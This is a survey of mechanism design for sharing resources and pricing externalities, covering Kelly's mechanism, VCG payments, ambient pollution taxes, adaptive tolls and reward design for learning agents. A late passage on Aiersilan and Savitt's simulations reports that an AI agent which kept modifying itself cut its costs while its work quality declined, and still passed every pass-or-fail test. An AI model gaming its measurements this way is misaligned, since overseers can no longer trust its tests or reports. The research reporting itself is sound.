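A data link has a fixed capacity, so one user can have more only if others have less. VCG payments would divide it efficiently, but each user would have to report a curve showing what every possible share was worth. Under Frank Kelly's mechanism, each user reports only one number, the amount of money it will pay, and receives a share of the link equal to its share of the total bids. *On the Efficiency of the Proportional Allocation Mechanism for Divisible Resources* (2015) notes that several distributed computing systems have divided their resources this way.

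If the link's capacity is 1, the price per unit is the sum of the bids. Users who take this price as given bid until their last unit is worth the price to them. The last unit is then worth the same to every user, so the division is efficient. The price also equals what that unit would have been worth to another user, so each user pays for the externality without anyone having to calculate it.

A price-anticipating user realises that a higher bid raises the price of its whole share. If vᵢ(xᵢ) is the value of its share, it stops where

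vᵢ′(xᵢ)(1 − xᵢ) = the price.

A user with a large share therefore holds back more than a user with a small one. Suppose one large user values the link at 1 per unit and many tiny users value it at 0.5. Total value is highest, at 1, when the large user has the whole link. But the tiny users push the price to 0.5, and the large user stops at half the link. Beyond that point, more capacity would cost it over 1 per unit, counting the higher price on what it already has. The total value is then 0.75, with 0.5 from the large user and 0.25 from the tiny users.

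Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that this is the worst possible case. *A Unified Framework for Uniform-Price Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (Caragiannis, Fotakis and Skoulakis, 2026) reports that price-anticipating users lose at most a quarter of the optimal value, however many there are. This bound requires each user's value to be concave, meaning that each further unit is worth no more than the one before.

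The guarantee is weaker in other settings. If the operator can add capacity at a cost, the loss can reach about 34% of the best possible surplus, according to *Efficiency Loss in a Network Resource Allocation Game*. When users are unsure what the link is worth to others, the 2015 paper proves a guarantee of only about 38% of the optimal value. A different way of dividing the link can improve on Kelly's rule even if users still pay their bids. Sujay Sanghavi and Bruce Hajek found a rule for two users that loses at most an eighth, and *The efficiency of resource allocation mechanisms for budget-constrained users* (2017) notes that no pay-your-bid rule has a better guarantee for two users.

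### VCG payments from one-number bids

The operator can remove the loss altogether by changing what users pay. Johari and Tsitsiklis (2009) and, independently, Sichao Yang and Hajek combined one-number bids with VCG payments. Each user's number, θᵢ, selects a curve from a family chosen by the operator, such as θᵢ ln xᵢ. The operator then calculates the division and the Clarke payments as if these curves were the users' true values.

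The curves need the right slope only at the efficient division, so they don't have to match the users' real values everywhere. A single number is enough to set the slope at one point.

Suppose user 1 values a share x of a link at 3x − x² and user 2 values it at 2x − x². The best division gives user 1 three-quarters of the link and user 2 one-quarter, where another unit is worth 1.5 to each. Each bid θᵢ represents a logarithmic value curve, θᵢ ln xᵢ, whose slope is θᵢ/xᵢ, so bids of 1.125 and 0.375 give both curves a slope of 1.5 at these shares. User 1 pays −θ₂ ln x₂, the amount that user 2's curve falls when its share drops from 1 to x₂. Taking slightly more would cost user 1 another θ₂/x₂ = 1.5 per unit, which equals what another unit is worth to it. The same is true of user 2, so the bids are an equilibrium.

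| Scheme | User 1's share | Total value | User 1 pays | User 2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly, price-taking users | 75% | 2.125 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| Kelly, price-anticipating users | 60% | 2.08 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| VCG, full value curves | 75% | 2.125 | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| One-number bids with VCG payments | 75% | 2.125 | 0.52 | 0.32 |

Unlike full VCG, the one-number version doesn't give users a dominant strategy. User 1's best number depends on user 2's, so they have to know enough about each other, or bid often enough, to find an equilibrium. The equilibrium they find may also be inefficient. If user 2 bids 3 and user 1 bids nothing, user 2 gets the whole link for free. User 1 can't gain by bidding, because even its first unit is worth 3 and would cost at least that much. The total value is then 1, less than half of the optimum. Caragiannis and colleagues note that such equilibria can be arbitrarily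 bad.

With logarithmic curves, this can happen only when a single user makes a positive bid. If at least two do, all active users value their last unit of capacity equally at equilibrium, and the division is efficient. The operator could rule out the bad equilibrium by entering a small bid itself, though this would leave a little capacity unused. Rajiv Maheswaran and Tamer Başar proposed a family of payments that includes the logarithmic one. Caragiannis and colleagues write that Maheswaran and Başar's scheme has a unique, efficient equilibrium, but for the logarithmic payment this can be true only if at least two users make positive bids.

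Under these schemes, users generally pay different prices per unit. Caragiannis and colleagues propose a way to charge everyone the same price and still come close to full efficiency. Shares are proportional to bids raised to the power 1/α, where the operator chooses α between 0 and 1. When α is 1, this is Kelly's mechanism. At equilibrium, users get at least

(1 + 2√α)/(1 + √α)²

of the optimal value, which is 75% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 0.01. But at 0.01, a user that bids 1% more than another gets 2.7 times as much of the link, so small mistakes in bidding could lead to a very uneven division. The efficiency guarantee applies only once users have reached the equilibrium.

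## Charges based on group totals, 1982 to 2026

A road operator can see which cars use a road, but an authority that finds too much phosphorus in a lake often cannot tell which farms it came from, so it has to base any charge on the total. Firms have a similar problem when they can measure what a team produces but not how hard each member works.

### Sharing a team's output

Suppose two partners run a business. Each unit of effort adds 10 to their joint output, and supplying *a* units costs a partner *a*²/2. Each should supply 10 units, for an output of 200. If they split the output equally, each gets only 5 of the 10 that a unit of effort adds, so each supplies 5 units. Output minus the cost of effort is then 75 instead of 100.

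Bengt Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that no way of dividing the whole output between two partners gives efficient effort. Let sᵢ(x) be partner i's pay when output is x. For efficient effort, each partner's pay must rise by the full value of any extra output, so sᵢ′(x) must be 1 for both partners. But if their pay always adds up to x, the two slopes add up to 1, so they cannot both be 1.

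*Moral hazard in teams* (Border 2004) gives a full proof that also covers rules under which pay jumps at certain outputs. If output falls slightly short, nobody knows who slacked. Each partner's pay must therefore fall by at least what that partner would have saved by causing the shortfall alone. Near the optimum, that saving is almost the whole shortfall, so the partners' total pay would have to fall by about twice as much as output.

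An outsider can make up the difference. If each partner receives x − 100, they get 100 each when output is 200, and the outsider gets nothing. If output falls to 190, each gets 90 and the outsider keeps 10. If it rises to 210, the outsider has to add 10. Holmstrom argued that this gives someone outside the team, such as a firm's owner, a useful role.

The outsider could instead pay each partner 100 if output reaches 200 and nothing otherwise. This never costs the outsider money, but neither partner working is also an equilibrium, because reaching the target alone would cost one partner 200, more than the payment of 100. The outsider also gains if the team just misses the target, and could afford to bribe one partner to slack.

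### The ambient tax

Kathleen Segerson applied Holmstrom's idea to water pollution in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985), published as a journal article in 1988. Under the proposed scheme, every farm pays according to the total pollution in the water. Economists call this an ambient tax.

Let Bᵢ(xᵢ) be farm i's profit when xᵢ kilograms of phosphorus wash off its land, and let D(X) be the damage from the total, X. If every farm pays D(X), give or take a fixed sum, farm i maximises Bᵢ(xᵢ) − D(X). It stops where

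Bᵢ′(xᵢ) = D′(X),

which is also the condition for the group's best outcome. This is the central identity again, since farm i's payoff equals the group's total minus the other farms' profits, which farm i does not affect. The best outcome is therefore a Nash equilibrium. If every kilogram does the same harm, each farm's best choice doesn't even depend on the others. Rain makes the total unpredictable, but a farm that cares only about its average payoff still has the right incentive.

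Suppose 10 kg would wash off each of ten farms, cutting this by z kg costs a farm z²/2, and each kilogram does damage of 4. Each farm should cut 4 kg, which leaves a total of 60 kg and damage of 240. Three taxes achieve this:

| Tax | Each farm pays | Authority collects |
|---|---|---|
| 4 per kg of the farm's own runoff | 24 | 240 |
| 4 per kg of total runoff | 240 | 2,400 |
| 4 per kg of total runoff above 60 kg | 0 | 0 |

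The second tax collects ten times the damage because every farm pays for all the damage. The third avoids this by turning into a subsidy when the total is below 60 kg. But if a dry year reduces the total to 50 kg, the authority must pay each farm 40, or 400 in total, although damage has fallen by only 40.

Segerson's other option is a fixed penalty on every farm whenever pollution exceeds a target. If the penalty is 400 and cutting one more kilogram reduces the chance of missing the target by one percentage point, a farm that makes the cut saves 4 in expected penalties. The authority never pays subsidies, but to set the penalty it must estimate the farms' costs, the damage, and how each farm's practices affect the water.

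### Collusion, exit and risk

An ambient tax works as intended only if farms act separately. In the example, another kilogram of runoff costs the farm that emits it 4 in tax, but costs the ten farms 40 in total. If the farms cooperated, they would cut their runoff to zero at a total cost of 500, which is worse than having no policy and leaving damage of 400. Under the tax with a 60 kg threshold, the authority would also have to pay them 2,400.

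A tax of 0.4 per kilogram of total runoff would be right for farms that cooperate, but farms that act separately would cut only 0.4 kg each under it. In *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, Millock and Salanié (2005) suggest offering the group a choice between this low ambient tax and an ordinary tax on each farm's measured runoff. In the example, cooperating farms would bear a cost of 32 each under either tax, so a small discount on the ambient tax would lead them to choose it. Farms that act separately would bear a cost of 38.5 each under the ambient tax and 32 under the ordinary one, so they would accept measurement. The authority would pay to measure individual runoff only in groups that don't cooperate.

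The tax can also lead to the wrong number of farms. A farm that earns 100 before the tax and any cuts would close rather than pay 240, although it does only 24 of damage. With the 60 kg threshold, a farm that earns 20 would stay open, because it pays 8 for its cuts and no tax. It should close, since its damage and cutting costs total 32. A threshold of 54 kg, which is what the other nine farms emit, would make each farm pay 24, so the first farm would stay open and the second would close. But the authority would have to work out a new threshold whenever a farm opened or closed.

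Risk is another problem, because if heavy rain adds 30 kg to the total, each farm owes another 120, however careful it has been. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, notes that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't always work when team members dislike risk. His "massacre" contract punishes all but one member when output is low. It keeps the money within the team and produces efficient effort in more cases than any other contract that does so. Cooperation also reduces the risk, since a tax of 0.4 would cut the extra charge from 120 to 12.

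Farms may pay less than these examples suggest if the authority adjusts the tax over time. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, considers a rate that rises when pollution is above a target and falls when it is below. Farms then cut their pollution partly to keep the rate down, and they have more reason to do so under an ambient tax, where each farm pays the rate on everyone's pollution. Suppose the rate rises by 0.0032 a year for each kilogram above 60, and farms discount future payments by 5% a year. By Karp's formulas, the ambient tax settles at 0.16 per kilogram and costs each farm 9.6 a year, while a tax on each farm's own runoff settles at 3.62 per kilogram and costs each farm 21.7 a year. If the rate adjusts more slowly, the ambient tax can cost farms more than the tax on their own runoff.

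These charges work only if polluters realise that they affect the total. A few farms around a lake may realise this, but the drivers in a city won't. Real cases are rare, but Karp mentions Florida's Everglades Forever Act, under which a land tax rises if total phosphorus doesn't fall enough. Segerson and Wu (2006) study an ambient tax that serves only as a threat to encourage voluntary cuts.

### Laboratory tests

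John Spraggon tested these schemes on students. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments as a Solution to Group Moral Hazards* (Spraggon 1998) compares four of them and reports that some could greatly reduce moral hazard for the group as a whole. *Exogenous Targeting Instruments Under Differing Information Conditions* (Spraggon 2007) reports an experiment in which groups of six played polluters who would emit 600 units in total if left alone. Each subject paid 0.3 for every unit of the group's total above 150, or received 0.3 for every unit below it. Whatever the others did, each subject did best by cutting 75 units, and if all six did so, the total would be exactly 150.

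In some groups all six subjects were alike, while in others three were large polluters and three were small. The table shows the average totals, with three groups in each case:

| What subjects knew | Identical polluters | Large and small polluters |
|---|---|---|
| Only their own payoffs | 151 | 197 |
| Also the size of the group | 175 | 175 |
| Also everyone else's payoffs | 158 | 170 |

The tax therefore achieved most of the intended reduction in every case. But a group can reach the right total even if the wrong people make the cuts. If all six subjects in a mixed group emitted 25 units, the total would be 150, but the group would get only 89% of the possible gain. Spraggon (2002) analysed individual choices and found that two-thirds of subjects behaved as if they were maximising their own payoffs. Another 28% seemed to have other aims, and 6% chose at random.

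The subjects didn't collude, although they had a strong reason to. When the polluters were identical, each would have earned 50 if everyone had emitted nothing, compared with 13.75 at the target. Farmers who have known each other for years might collude.

### Paying for deviations from the average

In December 2025, Daniel Andrei and Lorenzo Garlappi proposed a scheme in *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* for almost the opposite situation, in which the regulator can measure what each agent does but doesn't know how much good it will do. The regulator could therefore use the scheme for the area of wetland that each farm restores to filter the water, but not for runoff that it cannot trace to particular farms.

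Let aᵢ be agent i's action and A the average action. The regulator also observes an outcome, Ω, such as the quality of the lake. The outcome equals κA plus the effect of conditions that nobody fully knows, where κ measures how much the average action matters. If S(Ω) is the value of the outcome to each agent, agent i receives

(aᵢ − A) × p(Ω), where p(Ω) = κS′(Ω).

An agent pays if it does less than average. The transfers sum to zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero, and everyone faces the same price.

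With very many agents, no single agent can noticeably change A or Ω. Each agent therefore increases its action until the cost of doing slightly more equals the price it expects, given what it knows. That price is the social value of doing slightly more, so each agent uses its information in the way that is best for the group. Andrei and Garlappi prove that agents cannot do better without sharing their information.

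Suppose many farms surround a lake, and restoring *a* hectares costs each farm *a*²/2. The lake's quality is the average area restored plus a natural contribution, which is equally likely to be 0 or 4. One more unit of quality is worth 10 − Ω to each farm. Half the farms know the natural contribution, and the rest know only the odds.

| Policy | Average area if nature adds 0 | Average area if nature adds 4 | Average welfare per farm |
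|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 16 |
| Flat subsidy of 4 per hectare | 4 | 4 | 32 |
| Andrei and Garlappi's transfers | 4.67 | 3.33 | 32.67 |
| Best possible if everyone knew | 5 | 3 | 33 |

Under the transfers, the informed farms restore 5.33 hectares when the natural contribution is zero and 2.67 when it is 4, while the uninformed farms always restore 4. Knowing the natural contribution is worth about 0.89 to a farm, so the transfers give farms a reason to find it out, which the flat subsidy would not.

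To set the price, the regulator must know κ and the value of a better outcome, but not the farms' costs, the odds or which farms are informed. Kaplow and Shavell had already proposed charging firms at the end of each period according to their measured total emissions. Andrei and Garlappi's price can also respond to conditions the regulator never observes, as long as they affect the outcome.

Andrei and Garlappi take no position on small groups. Their transfer is the same as a subsidy whose cost the farms share equally, so with two farms, each would pay half of its own subsidy. If the farms are alike and enjoy the benefits themselves, this does no harm, because each farm's own gain from a cleaner lake makes up for the lost incentive. If other people get the benefits, the incentive is only half as strong as it should be. Differences between farms also matter, because a farm that restores more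 than average gains by restoring less to keep the price high. For example, if nature is known to add nothing and restoring land costs the second of two farms twice as much as it costs the first, they would restore 5.26 and 3.16 hectares, when the best areas are 5.71 and 2.86.

Andrei and Garlappi allow only for disagreement about facts. If people disagree about how much a clean lake is worth, the regulator has to choose a value, and any error in that value causes an error in the price. The regulator may also be unsure how much a hectare of wetland helps. The outcome also has to appear soon enough to settle the payments, which would be difficult for a price tied to global temperature.

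Some firms can lose under the scheme even though its budget balances. Andrei and Garlappi argue that agents would accept the scheme because they expect transfers of zero on average, but a firm that knows it is a large polluter expects to pay. Suppose half of the firms would emit 15 units and half would emit 5, cutting z units costs a firm z²/2, and each unit of average emissions costs every firm 4. Under the scheme, every firm cuts 4 units, which costs it 8, and gains 16 from cleaner surroundings. Each large firm also pays 20 to the small ones, so it ends up 12 worse off than with no policy.

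The scheme can discourage actions as well as encourage them. In one of Andrei and Garlappi's examples, firms invest in AI to take business from each other, and those that invest more than average would pay the rest.

### A tax rate that depends on total emissions

Larry Karp returned to small groups in *The role of information and market concentration in regulation* (Karp 2025), a paper for the January 2026 meeting of the Allied Social Science Associations. The paper describes a "smart tax" that requires the regulator to measure each firm's emissions. Each firm pays only for its own emissions, unlike under the ambient tax, but the rate per unit rises with total emissions.

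Suppose three firms suffer equally from pollution, and their combined marginal damage equals their total emissions, E. If damage is unrelated to the cost of cutting emissions, Karp's formula gives a tax rate of E/2. When each firm emits 4 units, the total is 12 and the rate is 6. A firm that emits another unit pays 6 in tax on it, pays 2 more on its other 4 units because the rate rises by 1/2, and bears 4 of the damage. These add up to 12, the full marginal damage.

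The firms have to guess the total before they choose their emissions. Karp considers this reasonable when there are only a few firms, since they would also have to guess it under an ordinary tax to predict the damage to themselves. When there are very many firms, he prefers tradable certificates whose price determines how much emission each one allows.

The regulator must know the number of firms and how quickly costs and damage rise with emissions. It must also know whether high costs tend to coincide with high damage. If they do, the rate should rise more steeply with total emissions.

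Karp's formula also assumes that a firm with high costs expects every other firm's costs to be just as high. If the three firms' costs are instead unrelated and one firm alone emits an extra unit, marginal damage rises by 1, but that firm's marginal cost of emitting, counting both the tax and its share of the damage, rises by 4/3. The firm therefore responds too little to its own costs. In this case, the rate should rise by only 1/3 for each unit of total emissions, with a fixed amount added to keep average emissions right. To choose between 1/2 and 1/3, the regulator has to know how closely the firms' costs move together.

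## Charges estimated while agents learn, 1999 to 2026

A centre that doesn't know the right charge can start with a rough one and correct it as people respond. Kaplow and Shavell suggested this for pollution taxes but did not prove that the corrections would lead to the right rate. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) proposed a rule for revising the charges and gave conditions under which the charges reach the optimum. A revised version appeared in March 2025.

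### The rule

Each player i chooses an amount xᵢ and pays a charge of pᵢ per unit. Let ℓᵢ be the player's own cost before the charge and Φ the social cost. As before, the player's externality is marginal social cost minus its own marginal cost:

eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ − ∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ.

In each round, the centre moves the charge part of the way towards the externality at present behaviour:

new pᵢ = (1 − β)pᵢ + βeᵢ,

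where β is a step size between 0 and 1. The charges stop changing only when pᵢ = eᵢ for every player. Each player's marginal cost, including the charge, is then

∂ℓᵢ/∂xᵢ + eᵢ = ∂Φ/∂xᵢ.

When the players have also reached an equilibrium, none of them can reduce this cost further, so no small change in behaviour would reduce Φ. Because Φ is strictly convex, the players must be at its lowest point.

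In the shared service, each user's externality is the number of units the other takes. At a charge of p per unit, each user takes (20 − p)/4 units. The table starts with no charge, uses a step of 0.5 and lets the users settle after each revision:

| Revisions so far | Charge per unit | Units each | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 4.38 | 79.3 |
| 2 | 3.44 | 4.14 | 79.9 |
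| 3 | 3.79 | 4.05 | 79.99 |

Each revision removes five-eighths of the remaining distance to the right charge of 4.

### When the charges settle

Besides a sensible step size, the proof requires that the players settle at an equilibrium under any fixed set of charges, however they learn. The charges must also change more and more slowly relative to the players' behaviour. For example, in round k, players could move a fraction 1/k^0.6 of the way towards their new choices while the centre adjusts the charges with a step of 1/k. In round 100, the players move about 6% of the way and the centre 1%. In round 10,000, the figures are 0.4% and 0.01%.

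Shrinking steps average out random measurement errors, yet still add up to enough for the charges to change by any amount. However, a centre that has been shrinking its steps for years will respond slowly if demand changes. The constant step in the table would keep up better, but random errors would keep moving the charge.

The last requirement is that the game be one in which the charges would move towards the right values if the players always reached equilibrium at once and the centre made tiny revisions. One way to prove this is to find a measure of distance from the right charges that always falls. For the two users, the sum of the squared gaps is such a measure.

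Maheshwari and colleagues check the requirement in particular games. For a general road network, they prove only that tolls converge to the right values if they start close enough to them. In the 2022 version, they prove that tolls converge from any starting point when the network consists of parallel roads between two places.

That version also considers competing firms whose output x each does environmental damage of λx². The price falls by δ for each extra unit sold. The charges converge if λ is greater than δ, and the charge on each firm is

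2λ × (its own output) + δ × (its rivals' output).

The first part is the marginal environmental damage. The second is the revenue that rivals lose, and buyers gain, when the price falls. The social cost in this example leaves out buyers, so the charge makes the firms restrict output like a cartel. Suppose there are two firms, the price is 12 above the production cost when output is zero, δ is 1 and λ is 2. The charges lead each firm to produce 1.5 units, although 2 would be best if the social cost included buyers. The proof guarantees only that the players minimise the social cost the centre specifies.

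To apply the rule, the centre must measure the marginal private and social costs at the players' current behaviour. This may be easy when the private cost cancels, as it does for the two users, or when the harm is measurable delay on a road. Otherwise, the centre needs to know each player's marginal cost, which is often private information. Maheshwari and colleagues leave estimating such costs from behaviour alone to later work.

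### Following the gradient instead

Another approach is to change the charges in whichever direction reduces the social cost fastest. To calculate that direction, the centre has to know how the equilibrium responds to each charge. This usually requires knowing each player's marginal cost and how it changes with everyone's behaviour.

Maheshwari and colleagues show that this method can get stuck even with two identical roads. The travel time on each road, in hours, equals the fraction of drivers who use it, so the average journey is shortest, at half an hour, when the drivers divide equally. If the tolls differ by more than 1, everyone uses the road with the lower toll. A small change in either toll then changes nobody's route, so the gradient of the social cost is zero and the method stops.

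Suppose the tolls start at 2 and 0. The gradient method leaves them there, with everyone spending an hour on the second road. The externality rule, with a step of 0.5, works as follows:

| Revisions so far | Toll on road 1 | Toll on road 2 | Share on road 1 | Average time in hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 25% | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 50% | 0.5 |

The first revision lowers the toll on the empty road because a driver there would delay nobody. This rule compares each toll with the harm a driver on that road would cause now, so it works even if drivers didn't respond to the last small change. The gradient method would also have worked if the tolls had started less than 1 apart and the centre had used small steps.

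### The cost of a wrong estimate

The centre may misjudge the harm. Suppose it thinks that the slope of the price in the shared service is k, when the true slope is 1. It will charge each user k times the other's use, and both will settle at

20/(4 + k)

units. Total welfare is 80 minus five times the squared distance from 4 units, and the most the charge can gain is 5. The share of this gain that the users achieve is therefore

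1 − 16(1 − k)²/(4 + k)².

The table compares this with a fixed tax that is wrong by the same factor:

| Estimate relative to the truth | Units each with the revised charge | Share of gain, revised charge | Share of gain, fixed tax of 4k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 4.44 | 80% | 75% |
| 10% too high | 3.92 | 99% | 99% |
| 1.5 times | 3.64 | 87% | 75% |
| Double | 3.33 | 56% | 0% |
| 2.67 times | 3 | 0% | −178% |

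Overestimating the slope does less damage under the revised charge than under a fixed tax, because the revised charge falls as use falls. When the estimate is double the true slope, the revised charge settles at 6.67, while the fixed tax stays at 8. If the estimate is more than 2.67 times the true slope, even the revised charge does more harm than having no charge.

Small errors lose very little of the gain, since the loss grows with the square of the error. Falk and Tsoukalas make the same point about their automation tax in *The AI Layoff Trap*. When behaviour is far from the optimum, the first step towards it brings a large gain, so a tax can be worthwhile even if its rate is imprecise. But a centre that is unsure of the slope should usually guess low. In the shared service, guessing half the true slope loses a fifth of the gain, while guessing double loses almost half.

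### Users who try to move the charge

These proofs assume that players respond to the charge without trying to change it. Maheshwari and colleagues argue that players may treat a slowly changing charge as nearly fixed. That is reasonable for a driver, who cannot noticeably affect a toll, but less reasonable for a user large enough to affect the charge.

Suppose the two users have settled at 4 units each, and user 1 then decides to take 10 units every round. User 2 keeps choosing what is best for itself at the current charge. One more unit for user 2 now adds 10 to user 1's bill, so the centre raises user 2's charge towards 10 and user 2's use falls towards zero. User 1's charge depends on user 2's use, so user 1's charge falls to zero as well.

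User 1 ends up with a payoff of 50 instead of 24. Total welfare falls from 80 to 50, below the 75 the users would have had with no charge. The centre has measured the harm correctly in every round, but user 1 has increased the harm it suffers in order to drive user 2 out. Without the scheme, user 1 would have little reason to do this, because it could gain at most about 0.6 by committing itself to a higher level of use.

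Slow revisions make the manipulation more expensive but do not prevent it. User 1 loses money at first because it pays for units it hardly values while user 2 is still there. Its total payoff takes six rounds to overtake what honest behaviour would have earned with a step of 0.5, and 28 rounds with a step of 0.1. A user that expects to stay permanently might therefore try the manipulation, though one that expects to leave soon won't.

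### Rewards for learning machines

Computer scientists met the same problem when designing groups of programs that learn by trial and error, a method known as reinforcement learning. Each program repeats the actions that earn it the most reward, and the designer wants those actions to benefit the whole system. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer addressed this problem in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999). The designer chooses the rewards, so there is no budget to balance and no program can opt out.

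The simplest solution is to reward every program with the performance of the whole group. This gives each program the right goal, but in a large group it can hardly tell whether its own action or someone else's caused a change in its reward. Wolpert and Tumer proposed rewarding agent i with

G(everyone's actions) − G(the same actions, with agent i's replaced by a fixed value),

where G measures the group's performance. They named this the "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what the world would have been like without him. Such rewards are now usually called difference rewards.

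The second term does not depend on agent i's action, so the central identity applies. Subtracting it also removes much of the noise from other agents. In the shared service, with the fixed value set to zero use, user 1's difference reward at the optimum is 80 − 56 = 24, the same as its payoff under the current-impact charge. The reward holds user 2's actions fixed, so the designer doesn't have to work out what user 2 would have done without user 1, which a Clarke payment would require.

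In one of Wolpert and Tumer's test problems, 168 people each choose one night of the week to visit a bar. In one version, a night with x visitors is worth xe^(−x/6) to them in total, which is highest when x is 6. The best plan is to send 6 people on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, for a weekly total of 13.2. If each person receives an equal share of their own night's value, people spread out evenly, with 24 on every night, and the weekly total is only 3.1.

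Under difference rewards, the even split is not an equilibrium. A person who switches nights improves the night they leave by 0.058 and worsens the night they join by 0.052, so switching raises their reward. The best plan is an equilibrium. To calculate each person's reward, the designer needs only the attendance on the night that person chose.

Wolpert and Tumer also simulated routers sending data packets through networks, rewarding each router for its estimated effect on total traffic delivered. Even with imperfect information, these routers delivered significantly more traffic than routers that always knew the quickest path for their own packets. They also avoided the slowdown that an additional link can cause for everyone in some of the networks.

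The choice of fixed value affects how easily an agent can learn. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* (2003) describes an "aristocrat utility", which compares an agent's action with its average action. This utility gives a clearer signal than the wonderful life utility but is harder to calculate.

### Learning the tax as well

Difference rewards require the designer to calculate how the group would have performed if one agent had acted differently. Hua, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *LOPT*, instead trained a separate program to set taxes. This tax planner receives the full state of a simulated world and everyone's actions. It takes a share of each agent's reward as tax and gives reward back as allowances, while the agents learn to act under its taxes. The planner's reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards before tax, with a penalty if taxes and allowances don't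 balance.

They tested it in a game called Escape Room, in which an agent earns 10 by opening a door, but only if enough others pull a lever. Each agent that pulls the lever loses 1, so self-interested agents wait for someone else to do it. With two agents, the best total is 9, when one pulls the lever and the other opens the door. With three agents, two must pull the lever, so the best total is 8. The planner taxed the winner and gave allowances to the others, which led the agents to these totals in a single step.

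In a longer game, Cleanup, agents earn rewards by picking apples, but the apples stop growing unless someone clears waste from the water. With five agents, one became a full-time cleaner and received large allowances. Two only harvested and paid heavy taxes, and the other two split their time between cleaning and harvesting. On two smaller maps with two agents, the method came close to the best possible total reward, while several rival methods did much worse on the larger map.

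The theory behind the method is less convincing than these results. Hua and colleagues define an agent's externality as the total reward when everyone acts optimally, minus the total when only that agent acts differently. This difference includes the change in the agent's own reward, so an agent that paid this amount would count that reward twice. If an action gained the agent 3 and cost the others 4, the agent would pay the net loss of 1 and still come out 2 ahead. The paper's formula also adds this amount to the agent's reward, but a tax should subtract it. The experiments don't depend on the formula, because the planner learns which taxes raise the total by trying them. But the planner needs accurate information on everyone's rewards, which self-interested people would have a reason to misreport.

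*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) compares payments with instructions in a simulation of farming and fishing households. Households controlled by language models mostly farmed, even when instructed to be altruistic. In another version, which solved for equilibrium strategies, households kept up a mix of farming and fishing when their payoffs included a quarter or all of the social cost of their choices. When their payoffs included none of it, they again relied on a single activity.

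### Charges that change nothing

Aiersilan and Savitt (2026), in *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, obtained the opposite result. They simulated AI agents that propose and accept interactions, each of which is either beneficial or harmful. They then made both parties to an interaction bear a share of the harm it was expected to do:

| Share of expected harm borne by each party | Average chance that an accepted interaction is harmful | Total welfare |
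|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.5% | 262 |
| 0.5 | 31.5% | 97 |
| 1 | 31.5% | −68 |

The agents followed fixed scripts, so the charge did not make their interactions any safer. It lowered their payoffs, but no script included a step in which an agent compared payoffs and chose differently.

The fall in welfare is also misleading. The agents behaved the same way in every row, so they did the same harm. The first row leaves this harm out, and the last row counts it twice because each party bears all of it. Only the middle row counts it once, which suggests that the true total was about 97 throughout.

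It is easy to work out what agents that did respond should do. In these simulations, a beneficial interaction is worth 2 to the pair. A harmful one costs the pair 1 and does 2 of additional harm. If p is the chance that an interaction is beneficial, its expected total value is

2p − (1 − p) − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 3,

so agents should accept it only if p is above 0.6. Leaving aside reputation and other charges, an agent that gets half the pair's surplus and bears none of the additional harm would accept anything above 0.33. If each party bears half the harm, the cutoff is exactly 0.6. If each bears all of it, the cutoff rises to 0.71, and the agents turn down some interactions that are worth having.

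Aiersilan and Savitt report that behaviour did improve in a companion simulation where agents could adapt the standard for accepting an interaction. When each party bore the full harm, the measured harmfulness of interactions fell by 34% and welfare rose by 137%.

They also tested a transaction tax, which they call Pigouvian. Raising it from zero to 30% cut welfare from 136 to 72, while interactions became slightly more harmful. Even responsive agents would have had little reason to become safer, because the tax is the same for harmful and beneficial interactions. Plott found the same problem with taxing a factory's output rather than its smoke.

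Agents that do respond may learn to improve the measurement instead of their behaviour. Aiersilan and Savitt estimate p from a score that gives a 20% weight to how engaged the other party seems. If the score is neutral and an agent raises only its engagement component from 0 to 1, the estimated chance of harm falls from 50% to 40% and the agent's charge falls by a fifth, even if the interaction was just as harmful. In another companion experiment, an agent that kept modifying itself cut its costs by 98% while the quality of its work declined. It still passed every pass-or-fail test, but continuous measures of quality showed the decline.

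## VCG payments in laboratories and auctions, 1996 to 2026

In experiments with VCG mechanisms, people often misreport their values, even though in theory they need no practice to do well, because an honest report is best whatever anyone else does.

### Do people tell the truth?

From 1987, John Kagel and others ran second-price auctions in the laboratory, telling each bidder what the item was worth to them. Saijo (2004), in *Design Science*, notes that bidders rarely bid this amount and usually bid more. The mistake is easy to make, because bidding 11 for an item worth 10 loses money only if the highest rival bid falls between 10 and 11.

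Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000) tested the pivotal mechanism, which is Clarke's mechanism for a yes-or-no decision on a public project. In the series of simple tests reported in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, subjects failed to report their true values. The economists could not explain the result, but concluded that the mechanism did not deserve further practical consideration.

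Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggested that people misreport because they find it hard to see why they should be honest. No report ever does better than the truth, but in any particular situation some other reports do just as well. According to Saijo and Yamato (2007), in *セキュア遂行*, just under 20% of subjects told the truth when they had only the rules, compared with nearly half when they also had payoff tables.

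Cason, Saijo and colleagues (2006), in *Secure Implementation Experiments*, compared the pivotal mechanism with one in which every false report lowers the player's payoff. They ran one 20-person session of each mechanism in Tokyo in 1998 and at Purdue University in the United States in 2003. Subjects played eight or ten rounds in pairs, with a new partner each time. They chose numbers from a payoff table and never saw the rules behind it.

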